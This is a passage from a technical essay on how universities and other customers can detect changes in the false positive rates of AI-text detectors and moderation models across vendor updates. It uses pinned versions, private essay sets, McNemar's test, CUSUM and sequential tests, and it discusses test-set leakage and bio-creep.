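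Flag rates have the same problem. Turnitin (2026) announced that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 were more than 80% AI writing, up from an average of 3% when its detector launched in April 2023. The 15% comes from the latest version of the detector and the 3% from the original. If the original caught only half of the essays that the latest version would catch, the 2023 share was about 6%, and it has since grown by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5. Turnitin could settle this by running the latest version on a sample of essays from 2023.

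### Recording the version and pinning it

The easiest remedy is to store the detector's version with every score, if the vendor supplies it. Copyleaks' *AI Text Detector Response* describes a field that gives the version of the detection model, such as "v11.0". Pangram's API documentation, *AI Detection*, also lists a version field, but describes it as the version of the API and gives "3.0" as an example. That field might not distinguish 3.3.1 from 3.3.2, so a customer should also store the date and the full response.

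Pinning lets a customer keep using one version of the detector until they decide to switch. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists a model dated 26 September 2024 and another called "latest", and a developer can request either. The sample request in GPTZero's *Don’t Train Your Models on Bad Data* includes a version field, which suggests that its customers may be able to choose a version too. Pangram's documentation lists no such option.

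Pinning a version prevents updates from changing the FPR, but the detector gradually falls behind the models it is supposed to catch. Pangram reports that version 3.3 was more than four times as good as 3.2 at detecting text from Claude Opus 4.7, so a school that had stayed on 3.2 would have missed much more of it. The benign material can also change while the detector stays the same. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* gives test results from September 2024 and covers no later datasets, so a developer who pins that model still has to test it on current posts.

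A pinned version also lasts only as long as the vendor keeps it running. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After the closure, researchers can still compare a new monitor with Perspective on those texts, but they can't get Perspective scores for new ones.

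### A private set of old essays

A customer who can't pin the detector's version can instead keep a private set of known negatives and rescore it on a schedule. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended something similar for benchmarks like HELM, where the organisers would rescore a control set whenever they add a model. A university could use essays written before 2022 that have never been online, one per student.

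A small set of texts is enough to detect a change. If an update changes 3% of predictions, the chance that at least one of 100 texts gets a new verdict is 95%. This assumes the 100 texts are typical of what the vendor's customers submit, so they should include AI-written and mixed texts as well as human ones. Scoring 100 texts of 500 words each costs $25 at the price The Decoder gives for Pangram 4, $0.05 per 100 words.

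Scores can change without an update. Compilatio's *Why Do AI Results Vary Between Analyses* explains that this vendor's results can also vary with the file format and from one run to the next. Scoring the set twice on the first day, in the same format, shows how much variation to expect from a single version.

Finding out whether the FPR has risen takes far more texts. For a hypothetical rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, the table compares two set sizes, each with an alarm level that gives roughly the same risk of a false alarm.

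| Texts | Flags expected at 0.01% | Flags expected at 0.05% | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 flags | 1.8% | 26% |
| 20,000 | 2 | 10 | 6 flags | 1.7% | 93% |

With 2,000 texts, the detector would most likely flag none before its false positive rate rose, and it would still flag none 37% of the time afterwards. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 flagged two of the 20,100 old web pages, the number expected at a rate of 0.01%, and the researchers could score the same pages with version 4.1. Because Pangram charges by the word, they had tested only a sample and capped each page at 750 words. A second run would cost up to $7,500 at The Decoder's price.

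### Comparing verdicts item by item

McNemar's test compares two versions on the same texts and ignores every text on which they agree. Let *b* be the number of texts that only the old version flagged and *c* the number that only the new one flagged. If the two versions have the same FPR, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. When there are many disagreements, one can compare

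(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

with 3.84, which it exceeds only 5% of the time if the rates are equal. For a handful of disagreements, the exact coin-toss probabilities are better.

Suppose the old version flagged two of 20,000 human essays and the new one flags ten. If the ten include the original two, then *b* = 0 and *c* = 8, and the probability of a split at least this uneven is 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%. If the new version cleared both of the original essays and flagged ten others, then *b* = 2 and *c* = 10, and the probability is 3.9%. The totals are the same in both cases, but the first is stronger evidence of a higher FPR. In a set of 2,000 essays, a change from no flags to one is no evidence of a higher FPR. If all the disagreements are new flags, at least six are needed for the probability to fall below 5%.

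A university can run this test after the vendor has retired the old version, provided that it stored the verdicts.

McNemar's test checks whether the false positive rate changed, but the rate can stay the same while different students are flagged. If a new version clears ten honest students whom the old one flagged and flags ten others whom it cleared, *b* equals *c* and the test detects no change. The ten newly flagged students are still worse off, and any whose draft passed under the old version will reasonably wonder what they did wrong.

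### Scores below the threshold

With so few flags, most of the information in a private set is in the scores of the unflagged texts. Suppose again that the scores for human essays follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.72 gives an FPR of 0.01%. If an update raises every score by 0.43, the FPR rises to 0.05%. In a set of 2,000 essays, the expected number of flags rises from 0.2 to 1, which is nearly impossible to notice. But the expected number of essays that score above 2 rises from about 45 to about 116, which is easy to notice.

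Real scores may be less helpful, because GPTZero gave hardly any of Jabarian and Imas's human passages a middling score, which would leave little to count. Vendors also change the scale. Pangram rescaled its scores in version 3.3, so a customer could have seen a jump in the share of essays above 0.25 even if every verdict had stayed the same. A shift in the lower scores is best treated as a reason to scan the larger set, since calculating the new FPR from the size of the shift requires knowing the shape of the curve.

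### Checking every month

If a university tests for a change every month at the usual 5% level, using different essays each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Factories that inspect their products every day have the same problem, and in 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to deal with it.

Suppose the university divides its old essays into batches of 2,000 and scores a fresh batch each month. It keeps a running total *S* that starts at 0, and updates it with

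new *S* = max(0, old *S* + flags in this batch − 0.5)

The 0.5 lies between the 0.2 flags expected at an FPR of 0.01% and the 1 expected at 0.05%, so *S* tends to fall back to zero while the FPR is low and to climb once it has risen. If the university raises an alarm when *S* reaches 2.5, three months in a row with one, one and two flags would take *S* from 0 to 0.5, then 1, and then 2.5. At an FPR of 0.01%, a false alarm comes on average once in about 280 batches, or 23 years. After a rise to 0.05%, the alarm comes after 5.4 batches on average.

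A five-month delay is longer than the ten weeks that a version of the detector may last. Scoring batches weekly would shorten the delay but use up the essays faster. Each batch must contain new essays, because a version that flags an essay in January will probably flag it again in February, and counting it every month would raise *S* even if the detector hadn't changed.

Anytime-valid tests also let the user look as often as they like. One simple version starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by 5 for every flagged text, because a flag is five times as likely at an FPR of 0.05% as at 0.01%, and multiplies it by 0.9996 for every unflagged text. After *n* texts with *k* flags, the value is approximately

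5^*k* × e^(−0.0004 × *n*)

If the FPR is still 0.01% or lower, the probability that this value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks or when they stop. Three flags in the first 4,000 texts give a value of 25, which is enough to conclude that the FPR is above 0.01%, but three flags in the first 8,000 give only 5, which is not enough. If the FPR is really 0.05%, the value reaches 20 after about 9,000 texts on average.

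This test works well for a change the vendor has announced, because the user can start it on the first day of the new version. It works poorly for a change at an unknown date. After 50,000 texts and five flags at the old rate, its value has shrunk to less than one in 100,000, and only a long run of errors would raise it again. The CUSUM never goes below zero, so it responds about as quickly in the fifth year as in the first.

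### How a private set leaks

Every time a university scores its private essays, it sends them to the detector's vendor. If the vendor trains the next version on them, the set is contaminated, and the measured false positive rate will fall without a matching fall for the university's students. This could happen without the vendor intending it, because old student essays that the detector wrongly flags are useful for hard-negative mining.

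GPTZero says that it does not store documents sent through its API, and that for dashboard users "only aggregate inputs are stored to improve the service". It doesn't explain there what an aggregate input is. The API is therefore the safer choice for a private set, but a customer may not have access to it. Epoch AI had to put its passages through Originality.ai's web page because its subscription did not include the API. For Pangram 3.1, Emi and colleagues write that the company owns or has a licence for all of its training data. Whether a customer's upload could become part of that data depends on the terms the customer accepted.

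Customers can also leak their essays to the vendor. A university that finds a false positive will want to report it to Pangram, which says that it works to reduce such errors. Reporting it gives Pangram the text and reveals that a person wrote it, so the university should then replace that essay in the set. If the university publishes the whole set so that others can check the results, it should replace all of the essays.

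The university can check for a leak by keeping some essays in reserve. It splits its essays at random into two groups, scores the first every month and leaves the second alone until the vendor releases a major new version. Suppose the new version flags one of 10,000 essays in the first group and nine of 10,000 in the reserve. If the groups were equally hard for the detector, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The reserve then gives the better estimate of the FPR, though the vendor has now received those essays too. This test needs a detector that makes enough errors to compare. At an FPR of 0.01%, each group would produce only about one flag.

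### Planned changes to medical devices, and bio-creep

Makers of medical software also want to improve their models, but in the United States a significant change to an approved model normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can instead have the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and what result counts as a pass. It also assesses the risks. The manufacturer can then release any update that stays within the plan and passes its tests.

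A university could ask for similar terms in its contract with a detector's vendor. The contract might let the vendor retrain the detector whenever a major language model comes out, provided the new version flags no more than a stated share of an agreed set of human texts. The vendor would number each version, tell customers before switching, and keep the old version running until students' appeals are over. Pangram has said it will never accept more false positives in exchange for fewer misses. That is a step in this direction, but the statement doesn't specify the test set or how large an increase would block a release.

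Such a plan can still fail through many small steps. In drug trials, researchers often test whether a new drug is at most a set margin worse than the current one. If each generation of drugs is slightly worse than the last but within the margin, the latest may be much worse than the first. Statisticians call this bio-creep.

Suppose a vendor accepts any update whose FPR is at most 20% higher than that of the version it replaces:

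| Updates | FPR | False flags among 9,800 human essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.012% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.025% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.062% | 6.1 |

Suppose each update raises the detector's false positive rate by 20%, starting from 0.010%. No customer would notice a single update. To have an 80% chance of telling 0.010% from 0.012%, a tester would need about 4.3 million benign texts for each version. By the tenth update the rate would be about 0.062%, and telling that version from the original would take only about 21,000 texts for each. Testers should therefore compare each new version with both the version it replaces and the first version the customer accepted.

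Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem for medical algorithms in a 2021 *Biometrics* paper. They simulated a developer who keeps proposing modifications and compared several rules for approving them automatically. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules with no guaranteed limit on errors. They also designed two rules that limited how often bad modifications were approved over the whole series of updates, without blocking many good ones.

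The rates Pangram publishes mostly fell between versions 3.1 and 3.3, so they show no sign of bio-creep. Turnitin's statement that it maintains a low rate would be consistent with either a slow rise or a fall. The two rules that Feng, Emerson and Simon designed assume that the population stays the same and that the developer keeps receiving cases with known outcomes. A detector's vendor can meet both conditions by applying the rules to human text from before 2022. This would keep the FPR on old writing from creeping upwards, but the guarantee would not cover this year's essays.
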